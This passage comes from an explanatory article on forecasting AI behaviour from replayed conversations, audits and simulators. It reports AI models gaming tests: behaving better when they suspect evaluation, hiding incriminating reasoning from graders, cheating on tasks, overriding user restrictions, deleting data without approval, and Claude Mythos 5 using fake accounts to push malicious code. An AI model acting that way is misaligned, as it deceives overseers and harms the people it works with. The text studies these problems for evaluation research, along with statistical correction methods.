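Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. It could also run some commands in the copied code and return the real output.

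To measure realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A judge can fail to spot differences that affect how a model behaves, so this is only indirect evidence for the forecasts. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding tasks, and OpenAI reports that its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones, just about, within the margin of error. However, the simulator probably does best when a model repeats steps from the original conversation, because it then has more to copy. GPT-5.4 would often repeat steps when replaying its own work, but a new model may take a different route.

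A later judge was harder to fool. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time. The simulator may have become less realistic for the newer model, or the newer judge may have been better at finding its mistakes.

### A version for outsiders

OpenAI can't share its users' conversations, so outside auditors can't repeat the main study. The researchers tested a substitute, WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models and compared the results with the real rates. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for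 guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at close to its real rate, although none of the models that wrote the original replies showed this behavior. Within each category, the models' ranking on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with their real ranking. An auditor could use such results to find large differences between models, but would often misjudge small ones.

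The substitute worked much less well for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble the tasks people now give to agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error for all misalignment categories, a factor of only 3.6, so the finding that errors were larger in these categories is more credible than the figure of 37.

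Outsiders also can't see the models' private written reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding it raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain, the error roughly tripled, presumably because the doubt often appears only in the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared models from four companies by asking GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour in the models' WildChat replies. For 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the audit that uses invented scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mainly measure a model's general quality, including ordinary faults such as inventing facts. The correlation therefore doesn't show that ordinary conversations reveal dangerous tendencies. They also had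 no deployment rates for the other companies' models, so they could not check either ranking against real use.

### One failure in ten million conversations

A replay can count only the failures that occur in its sample. If a failure happens in a fraction p of conversations and testers replay n of them,

expected cases = n × p

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, this gives:

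| Conversations replayed | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million, the study's total | 0.13 | 12% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations on average, testers who sample 10 million have a 37% chance of finding none. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

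People may not notice a new kind of failure from a single case. When Williams and colleagues searched for unknown misbehaviour, they assumed that they would recognise any type that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that their 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 were enough to find types with a rate of about 0.003% or more, at which they would expect 20 cases. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the same standard would require 200 million conversations. OpenAI says that, in its experiments, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

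The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations in which serious failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose risky conversations make up 1% of traffic and all the failures occur in them. If testers replay only those conversations, they need a hundredth as many conversations to expect one failure, and they divide the observed failure rate by 100 to estimate the overall rate. This works only if they can identify the risky conversations. Replaying old conversations also can't reveal a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, because those conversations may contain no request that would trigger it. Testers still need deliberate attacks and invented scenarios to look for such failures.

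### What the graders miss

Every rate in the study is the share of replies that graders flagged. The team used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half the cases in both settings would halve both the forecast and the observed rate, and the two would still match. A close match is therefore evidence that the replay resembles real use, but not that the company has counted its model's misbehaviour correctly.

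The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the grader that OpenAI used for coding agents. The grader gave a serious rating 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious misbehaviour, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases. The researchers also removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. Fewer than half of the cases previously rated serious kept that rating, although 95% were rated either serious or one level below. People mainly reviewed cases rated serious, so they might have missed many examples of a new kind of misbehaviour.

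### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI was already publishing estimates of this kind for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but called the system "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. In its July report on GPT-5.6, it changed how it presented the forecasts, comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, as the researchers had done when predicting directions. This comparison cancels a bias in the replay only if the bias affects both models by the same factor.

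The comparison predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of every 20 categories with no real change could appear to have changed. The simulation found no calculator hacking. That would have been weak evidence on its own, given the error for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI also checked the improved system by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

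The company did not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against that model's real rates. It had changed the replay system so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it said it would prioritize such checks in future. Repairs that improve the next forecast can make the previous one impossible to score. A team could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old system and graders until it has the real results.

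For coding agents, OpenAI came closer to checking its forecast against real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use showed increases of similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the older model's traffic. In *GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi found the model's willingness to override users' restrictions worrying both for practical use and in the long term.

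In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the grader relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and the report also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also referred to a test more often than Sol's did. The company found a similar drop from Sol to Astra when it kept only the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that the drop comes from Astra recognising the test, though the comparison can't rule out recognition that the models didn't write down. To find out how much of the drop comes from less revealing reasoning, people could review a random sample of unflagged runs from both models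 and count the serious misbehaviour the grader missed.

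## When the system recognises or is tuned to the test

A stand-in test can predict real-world behaviour for years and then stop, even though the test hasn't changed. Newer models may recognise the test and behave differently in it, a possibility OpenAI had to consider when GPT-6 Astra looked safer than its predecessor. Developers may also keep choosing whichever version scores best, until their systems suit the test better than the real world.

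### Telling a test from a conversation

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured three forms of it in GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to classify each one as a test or real use. They used other copies to search the model's original written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being evaluated, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

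| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
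| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

For each of the six kinds of conventional test, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

Replayed conversations were almost as hard to recognise as real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in this test, and a new model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

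The programming row shows why the measures need to be separate. The detector recognised every run, but the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment evaluation. A model may be able to recognise a test without considering whether it is being tested while it works, or it may consider this without writing it down.

Newer models very often consider that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's 26.8%, because the tests differ and considering a possibility is weaker than stating it as a fact. But so few runs remain in which the model didn't consider the possibility that testers can't learn much by comparing them with the others.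 The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A test can be obvious to a model and still give an accurate forecast, if the model behaves the same way regardless. Let q be the share of conversations in which the model suspects a test. Then

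observed rate = q × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 conversations when it suspects a test and in 10 of every 1,000 otherwise (invented numbers). Suppose also that it suspects a test as often as the GPT-5.2 detector did, in 99% of conventional tests and about 5% of replayed and real conversations. Its misbehaviour rate would then be about 1.1 per 1,000 in conventional tests and about 9.5 per 1,000 in both replayed and real conversations. If suspecting a test didn't change how often the model misbehaved, all three rates would be the same.

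To measure the difference between the two rates, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and compare its behaviour. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) described experiments of this kind, in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Tests would make such a model look safer than it is.

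OpenAI found the opposite error in tests of agents on long tasks. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models made good decisions less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised its success rate substantially if the explanation was correct and lowered it if the explanation was wrong.

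The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might continue despite a warning. The experiment shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but six models are too few to show how much of the gap those beliefs explain. Some of the gap may exist because the test situations were harder than the matched real ones.

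A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave a result more like Hobbhahn's. The task offered the model an easy way to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added sentence also hints at the objective, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that the mere fact of an evaluation matters little.

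Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a developer who compared the two models only on tasks designed to tempt them would greatly overestimate the difference.

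Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model's awareness of the test is connected to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the score at which awareness shapes a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look better or worse. A 43% rate could accompany a large understatement of bad behaviour or one too small to matter.

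A model can also treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran the model in simulated copies of the incident for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

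They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. A tester who dismissed such runs would be assuming that the model can recognise when people are real and would behave better if they were. Mythos 5 failed to recognise when people were real, and it did not behave better when they were.

### More realistic audits

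If recognition distorts a test, making the test more realistic should change the result. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tried this with Petri, the audit in which one AI model invents scenarios for another. The auditing model was given real instructions, tool descriptions and code to build its scenarios from. In each of five scenarios, the audited model had to fix a program so that it passed an impossible test, and the auditor told the model not to alter the test.

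A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared an audit transcript with one from real use and picked the one it thought was the audit. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, so 50% would mean it was guessing. The added material raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the target, also Sonnet 4.5, cheated.

This is some evidence that the fake-looking details had not been suppressing Sonnet 4.5's cheating, but other explanations remain. At 32.8%, the judge was still right about two-thirds of the time, so the target may have had enough clues left to recognise the audit. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure of its situation. With only 50 audits of each kind, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of less than about 20 points if the target cheated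 in about half of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the older Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly, with a wide margin of error.

The win rate therefore can't be used to measure how well an audit forecasts behaviour. Realism rose sevenfold while the forecast stayed much the same, and the study had no cheating rate from real use to compare with either version's forecast. Simulated customers pose the same problem, because those that most resemble people don't reliably give the most accurate success rates.

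Some scenarios look like tests however good their details are. In one, the target learned it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with the real material, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also often mistook real conversations containing harmful requests for the audit when it compared them with ordinary ones.

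If a model would suspect a test even in a real, rare emergency, q is high in both settings, and an obviously artificial test of such an emergency might predict the model's behaviour better than the win rate suggests. Nobody can check this without observing the model in real emergencies.

Kissane and colleagues found the win rate most useful for "hillclimbing", which means repeatedly changing something and keeping the changes that raise a score. Williams and colleagues did much the same with simulated tool responses for coding agents. Over eight rounds, they adjusted the simulator to fool a judge and then adjusted the judge to catch the simulator. A simulator that fools the judge it was tuned against may still be obvious to another model, and any score that people work to raise has this weakness.

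### The best of twenty equal candidates

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a controller whose true scores are all 70. Each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, so some versions get 68 and others 72, and the team picks the version with the highest score.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 70 + 1.87 × 2 = 73.7. It is no better than the others, and if the team measures it again, it will score 70 on average. If the team uses the winning score to forecast real performance, the forecast will be about 3.7 points too high.

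| Equally good versions tested | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 72.3 |
| 20 | 73.7 |
| 100 | 75.0 |
| 1,000 | 76.5 |

Versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the top-scoring version is worthwhile even though its score is too high. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer of 20 versions will appear about 5.3 points above average, and half of that lead will be real.

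Running each test four times and averaging the results would halve the random noise. But part of the error may come from the surrogate itself. A simulator with too little friction overrates controllers that slide along walls, and does so by the same amount every time. If these errors vary between controllers with a standard deviation of 2 points, the arithmetic of selection is unchanged, and repeating the test in the same simulator doesn't reduce them.

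### Simulation optimisation bias

Roboticists have worked out how this inflation arises when a program searches for a controller in simulation. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who doesn't know the real robot's exact masses, friction and delays. The designer draws n simulators with different values for these properties and looks for the controller with the highest average score across them. Let θ be a controller, ξ the properties of one simulator and J(θ, ξ) the controller's score there. Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over the n simulators drawn, and E is the average over all possible draws. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

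bias = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

The first term is the winner's average score in the simulators used to choose it. The second is the score of the truly best controller over the whole range of simulators. In the example of 20 equal candidates, the terms are 73.7 and 70.

The bias can't be negative. In any set of simulators, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best controller, because the search selects the highest scorer. Over many sets, the truly best controller's scores average to its true score, so the winners' scores average at least that much. The winner may also be worse than the truly best controller, in which case its score exceeds its own true score by more than the bias.

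Drawing more simulators shrinks the bias on average, because a controller is less likely to be lucky in all of them. If each controller's luck varies independently between simulators with a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging over four simulators cuts the bias from 3.7 points to about 1.9.

Muratore and colleagues turned this into a rule for deciding when to stop training. They train a candidate controller on one set of simulators, then train a rival on each of several newly drawn sets. They compare the candidate with each rival in that rival's simulators. If the rivals do much better there, the candidate has probably adapted too closely to its own simulators, and they start again with more simulators. If the check uses ten rivals, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the training data goes into the controller that the team will use.

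The result was tested on two real machines, one that keeps a ball at the centre of a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained in a single simulator had solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real machines they failed in all but 2 of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Controllers trained across many simulators mostly succeeded on the real machines.

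The procedure estimates how much a controller might lose in another simulator drawn from the same range. It does not estimate the loss for a robot outside that range, such as one with a kind of friction that none of the simulators includes. A later review, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), contrasts the bias with the correlation between simulated and real scores, which is a more direct check but requires real trials. It also describes a team that adjusted its simulator's settings to raise this correlation. The real results the team used for this were then no longer an independent test of the simulator.

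### How a held-out test wears out

If a team designs controllers in simulator A and tests them in simulator B, B can stop being a useful test even if the team never trains in it. Each time the team keeps the version that loses the fewest points in B and modifies it further, some information about B enters the design, and after enough rounds B is part of the development setting.

Such step-by-step improvement can inflate a score faster than choosing once among finished versions. Suppose 20 independent changes have no real effect, but each moves the score in B up or down at random, with a standard deviation of half a point, and these movements add up. A team that adopts only the best of the 20 gains about 0.9 points in B, while a team that adopts every change that raised the score gains about 4.

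An automated search can go through many more rounds than people can, and the AI agents that worked on weak-to-strong training inflated their results partly by keeping the luckiest of many training runs. Reusing a test doesn't always do serious damage, though. After researchers had tuned image classifiers to ImageNet for a decade, the best ones kept almost the same ranking on a newly collected test set.

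Tuning and recognition can also combine. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that misbehaves least in an audit. One version may score well because it behaves well everywhere, and another because it behaves well whenever it suspects an audit. Both get the same score, so choosing by score doesn't favour the first over the second. XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers recreated the July incident, and that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

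### Fresh tests, fewer queries and a final test

The simplest remedy for selection inflation is to measure the chosen version again on a surrogate that wasn't used to choose it. In the example of 20 equal candidates, the new score would average 70. But a fresh surrogate removes only the errors it doesn't share with the old one. A new set of audit scenarios, for example, may be as easy to recognise as the old set. Fresh surrogates also take time and money to build, and a team that changes its test every month can't easily compare this month's model with last year's.

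Another option is to limit how often developers can use the test and how much they learn each time. For a single choice among finished versions, this helps less than one might expect, since testing 20 versions instead of 100 lowers the inflation only from 5.0 to 3.7 points. It helps more against step-by-step tuning, because developers can't keep small lucky gains that they never see. If the test answers only "pass" or "fail", then k answers can steer a fixed procedure to at most 2ᵏ different final versions. With noise of standard deviation σ, the average inflation can't exceed

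σ × √(2k × ln 2)

If σ is 2 points, that is about 2.4 points after one answer and 7.4 after ten. The drawback is that developers who learn only that a version failed have little idea what to fix.

The strictest approach is to reserve one surrogate for the end and use it once, on the version that the team has already decided to release unless it fails. If it does fail, the team will want to repair the model and try again, but the surrogate will no longer be unused. Suppose the pass mark is 72 and the model's true score is 70, with the same noise as before. The model has a 16% chance of passing one attempt and a 58% chance of passing at least one of five. A team can set aside several final tests in advance, but it should report how many it has used. Even an unused final test gives a noisy score, and it measures performance on the surrogate rather than the target.

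None of this prevents recognition, since a model can recognise a test that nobody has used before. Testers can measure the effect of recognition, as Hsu and Arnesen did, by varying what they tell the model and comparing its behaviour with real use. Developers can also draw on several kinds of evidence, as in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, replayed conversations and adversarial audits. A model that recognises the fixed tests may not recognise a replayed conversation. But if the company uses all of these results to choose between versions of the model, it is tuning to all of them, and it still needs evidence that it didn't use to choose.

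## Correcting the surrogate with a few real measurements

A few real trials, run after the developers have settled on a version, provide evidence that played no part in choosing that version. There are usually too few of them to give a precise score, but they show how far off the surrogate is. Thousands of surrogate trials, which are easier to run, can then supply some of the missing precision.

Suppose a company has a list of 2,000 customer requests. Its chatbot attempts all of them with simulated customers and succeeds in 78%. The company then draws 50 of the requests at random and has people make them. The chatbot succeeds with people in 66% of the 50, while with simulated customers it had succeeded in 80% of the same 50 (the numbers are invented). The combined estimate is

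real score ≈ average surrogate score over all trials + average of (real − surrogate) over the paired trials

or 78 + (66 − 80) = 64%. This is two points below the 66% from people alone, because the simulation suggests that the 50 requests were slightly easier than the full list. If the chatbot scored 85% in development, the surrogate gap is 7 points and the corrected estimate of the real gap is 21.

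The estimate is unbiased because the 50 requests were chosen at random. Over many draws, the average difference in the sample equals the average difference across all 2,000 requests, so adding it cancels the simulator's error on average. A terrible simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If engineers had instead picked the 50 conversations where the simulated customer seemed suspiciously helpful, the correction would probably have been too large.

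Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, using a machine learning model's predictions as the surrogate. In one example, they tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 449 human-labelled images without a model, but only 189 when a computer vision model classified the rest. A similar question about deforestation took 21 labels instead of 35. Treating the predictions as real measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the true value in every application they tried.

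### How much a pair is worth

The simple formula trusts the surrogate fully, which can make the estimate worse than the real trials alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ:

estimate = average real score over the pairs + λ × (average surrogate score over all trials − average surrogate score over the pairs)

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the surrogate. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and surrogate results of the same trial. For n pairs and k further surrogate trials, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance with the best weight as

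variance = (variance of one real trial ÷ n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)]

When surrogate trials are plentiful, k/(n + k) is close to 1, and the variance is about (1 − ρ²) times that of the real trials alone. With ρ = 0.9, 20 pairs are therefore as informative as about 105 real trials (20 ÷ 0.19). With ρ = 0.5, they are only as informative as about 27.

These figures assume the team already knows the best weight. Usually it has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much less accurate this makes the corrected result. The table applies the paper's formula for normally distributed scores to 20 pairs with unlimited surrogate trials. The last column assumes scores vary equally on the surrogate and the target.

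| ρ | Real trials that 20 pairs are worth, best weight known | Weight estimated from the pairs | Weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 105 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 19 | 10 |

With 20 pairs, estimating the weight helps only if ρ is above about 0.24. Estimating it can also make the result look more certain than it is. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the usual intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the pairs in two, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other. A team that has pairs from an earlier version of its system can use those to set the weight.

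### Correlation from trial to trial

The correlations reported for robot simulators mostly use each controller's average score. The ρ in these formulas is the correlation across one system's individual trials, which can be close to zero even when the correlation across systems is high. For example, a simulator may correctly predict that controller 1 succeeds in 80% of attempts and controller 2 in 40%, without predicting which attempts will fail.

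Chance alone can lower ρ, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time from half of its starting positions and 10% of the time from the other half, and a perfect simulator reproduces both rates. If one real attempt is paired with one simulated attempt from the same position, ρ is only 0.64, because each outcome depends partly on chance. Averaging many simulated attempts from each position removes the chance variation from the simulated results and raises ρ to 0.8. Twenty pairs then give as precise an estimate as 56 real trials alone, instead of 34, with no extra work on the real robot.

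*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* used this kind of averaging in a method called SureSim. The researchers tested a controller that puts objects on a plate, using 60 real objects with five starting positions each. They ran 20 slightly varied simulations of each real attempt and also simulated up to 700 other objects. The trial-by-trial correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by over 25%.

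They then tested a general-purpose controller called π0 with objects in one of four positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out the fourth position, which was harder both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly identified the hard position, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the other three.

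The first saving is much smaller than the variance formula suggests. With ρ = 0.72, 60 pairs and 700 further simulations should give about the same precision as 115 real trials, but a 25% saving means they matched only about 80. Part of the reason is probably that SureSim fixes the weight at 1 and calculates intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which makes them wider. Their validity depends on the real and simulated objects coming from one pool. The team had only about 120 real objects, so it took the extra simulated ones from a public library and removed kinds with no real counterpart. If the remaining library objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high.

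Luo and colleagues report a much larger gain for self-driving cars. They reconstructed 138 recorded drives through intersections in a simulator and added 781 simulated drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.995, and the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives. The number of simulations limited the gain, since even with a perfect simulator the pairs couldn't be more informative than 138 + 781 = 919 real drives.

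On a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, so 200 pairs of simulated and real errors and 400 extra simulations barely improved the estimate. The researchers used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but lowered the variance of the final estimate by only about 6%, because those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate.

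### Human raters and simulated customers

The same method can reduce the number of human ratings needed to evaluate language models. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) studied whether three chatbots answered election questions differently depending on what users said about their race or party. They made 72 comparisons, each covering 186 questions. GPT-5-mini rated the similarity of the two answers to every question. People rated 40 answer pairs per comparison, and five people rated each pair, for a total of 14,400 human ratings.

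Forty pairs per comparison is not many, so for each comparison the researchers also used the other 71 to learn a curve that converts AI ratings into likely human ones. They then corrected the converted ratings with the comparison's own 40 pairs. This gave substantially narrower intervals. They didn't average the corrections across comparisons because that would bias the result if the AI's errors differed even slightly between them.

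The researchers could not check whether those intervals contained the true values, because people had not rated all the answers. They instead tested the method by treating GPT-5-mini's ratings as the truth and the older GPT-4o-mini's as the surrogate measurements. In that test, the intervals were too narrow when they estimated the weight from a few pairs, so they fixed it at 1 for the human ratings.

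Teams can also use real sessions to improve a customer simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used recorded sessions to write instructions that make a language model behave like particular users. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, this method brought the agent's success rates and ways of failing closer to those with real users than other methods that give the simulator a persona. A better simulator can raise ρ, but a team still needs pairs to correct the remaining errors. Those pairs should come from sessions that the simulator's makers did not use, since the simulator will probably match the sessions it was built from better than it matches new ones.

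### Choosing the real trials

The team first needs to decide how many pairs it can collect and how wide a margin of error it can accept. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for this planning. The safest procedure is then to list all the cases and use a random number generator to choose which ones to run for real.

A random sample may contain too few hard cases. The company with 2,000 requests could group them by how often the chatbot succeeded in repeated simulations, draw some from each group, and calculate a separate estimate for each. It would then average the estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the list. Separate estimates also let the correction differ between groups, which matters because simulated customers can overstate success on easy tasks and understate it on hard ones.

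Cases where a mistake would do the most harm need more trials than their share of the list. If 2% of requests to a pharmacy's chatbot concern drug doses, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The pharmacy could draw 20 pairs from the dose requests and 30 from the rest, then combine the two estimates as

overall estimate = 0.02 × dose estimate + 0.98 × estimate for the rest

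The dose estimate should also be reported separately, because even a complete failure on dose requests would lower the overall score by only two points. Luo and colleagues warn that an average can hide safety problems. Twenty pairs are also few when a failure would be serious. If none of the 20 real trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Testers can also concentrate real trials where they expect the surrogate to be least accurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* suggests this as an extension. The estimate stays unbiased if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection and testers give less weight to the kinds of cases they oversampled.

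### When a correction expires

A correction applies to one system, one surrogate and one mix of cases. If the company retrains its chatbot to ask for missing details, the chatbot may improve more with real customers than with simulated ones, because simulated customers volunteer those details anyway. If the real score is now only 5 points below the simulated one, subtracting the old 14 points will underestimate the real score by 9 points, and the old confidence interval will not account for that error.

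The company should therefore collect new pairs whenever it changes the chatbot or the simulated customer, and whenever the kinds of request change noticeably. It should also collect them at regular intervals, since customers' habits can change unnoticed. A few new pairs can't confirm that an old correction still holds. In the opening example, the real-minus-surrogate differences would typically have a standard deviation of about 40 points, so the average over 20 new pairs would have a standard error of about 9 points. Old pairs can still help choose the weight, since a poor weight makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

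A staged release can supply new pairs of surrogate scores and real measurements. Before the release, the company replays some of each user's past conversations with the new chatbot and records how often it fails, which gives a surrogate score for every user. It then gives the new chatbot to a random 1% of users and measures how often it fails with them. Each of these users provides one pair, and the company uses the pairs to correct the forecast for everyone else. If the corrected failure rate is below a limit set in advance, the company extends the release to 10% of users and repeats the calculation.

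Technology companies already use similar arithmetic to compare versions of their products. *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* (2025) lists Netflix, Booking, Meta and Microsoft among those that use data from before an experiment to make its results more precise. The users in the first stage of a staged release must be a random sample, because volunteers may be more skilled or forgiving than others. A staged release is also a poor way to learn about failures that are unacceptable even once, or that take months to appear.

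### When nobody can measure the target

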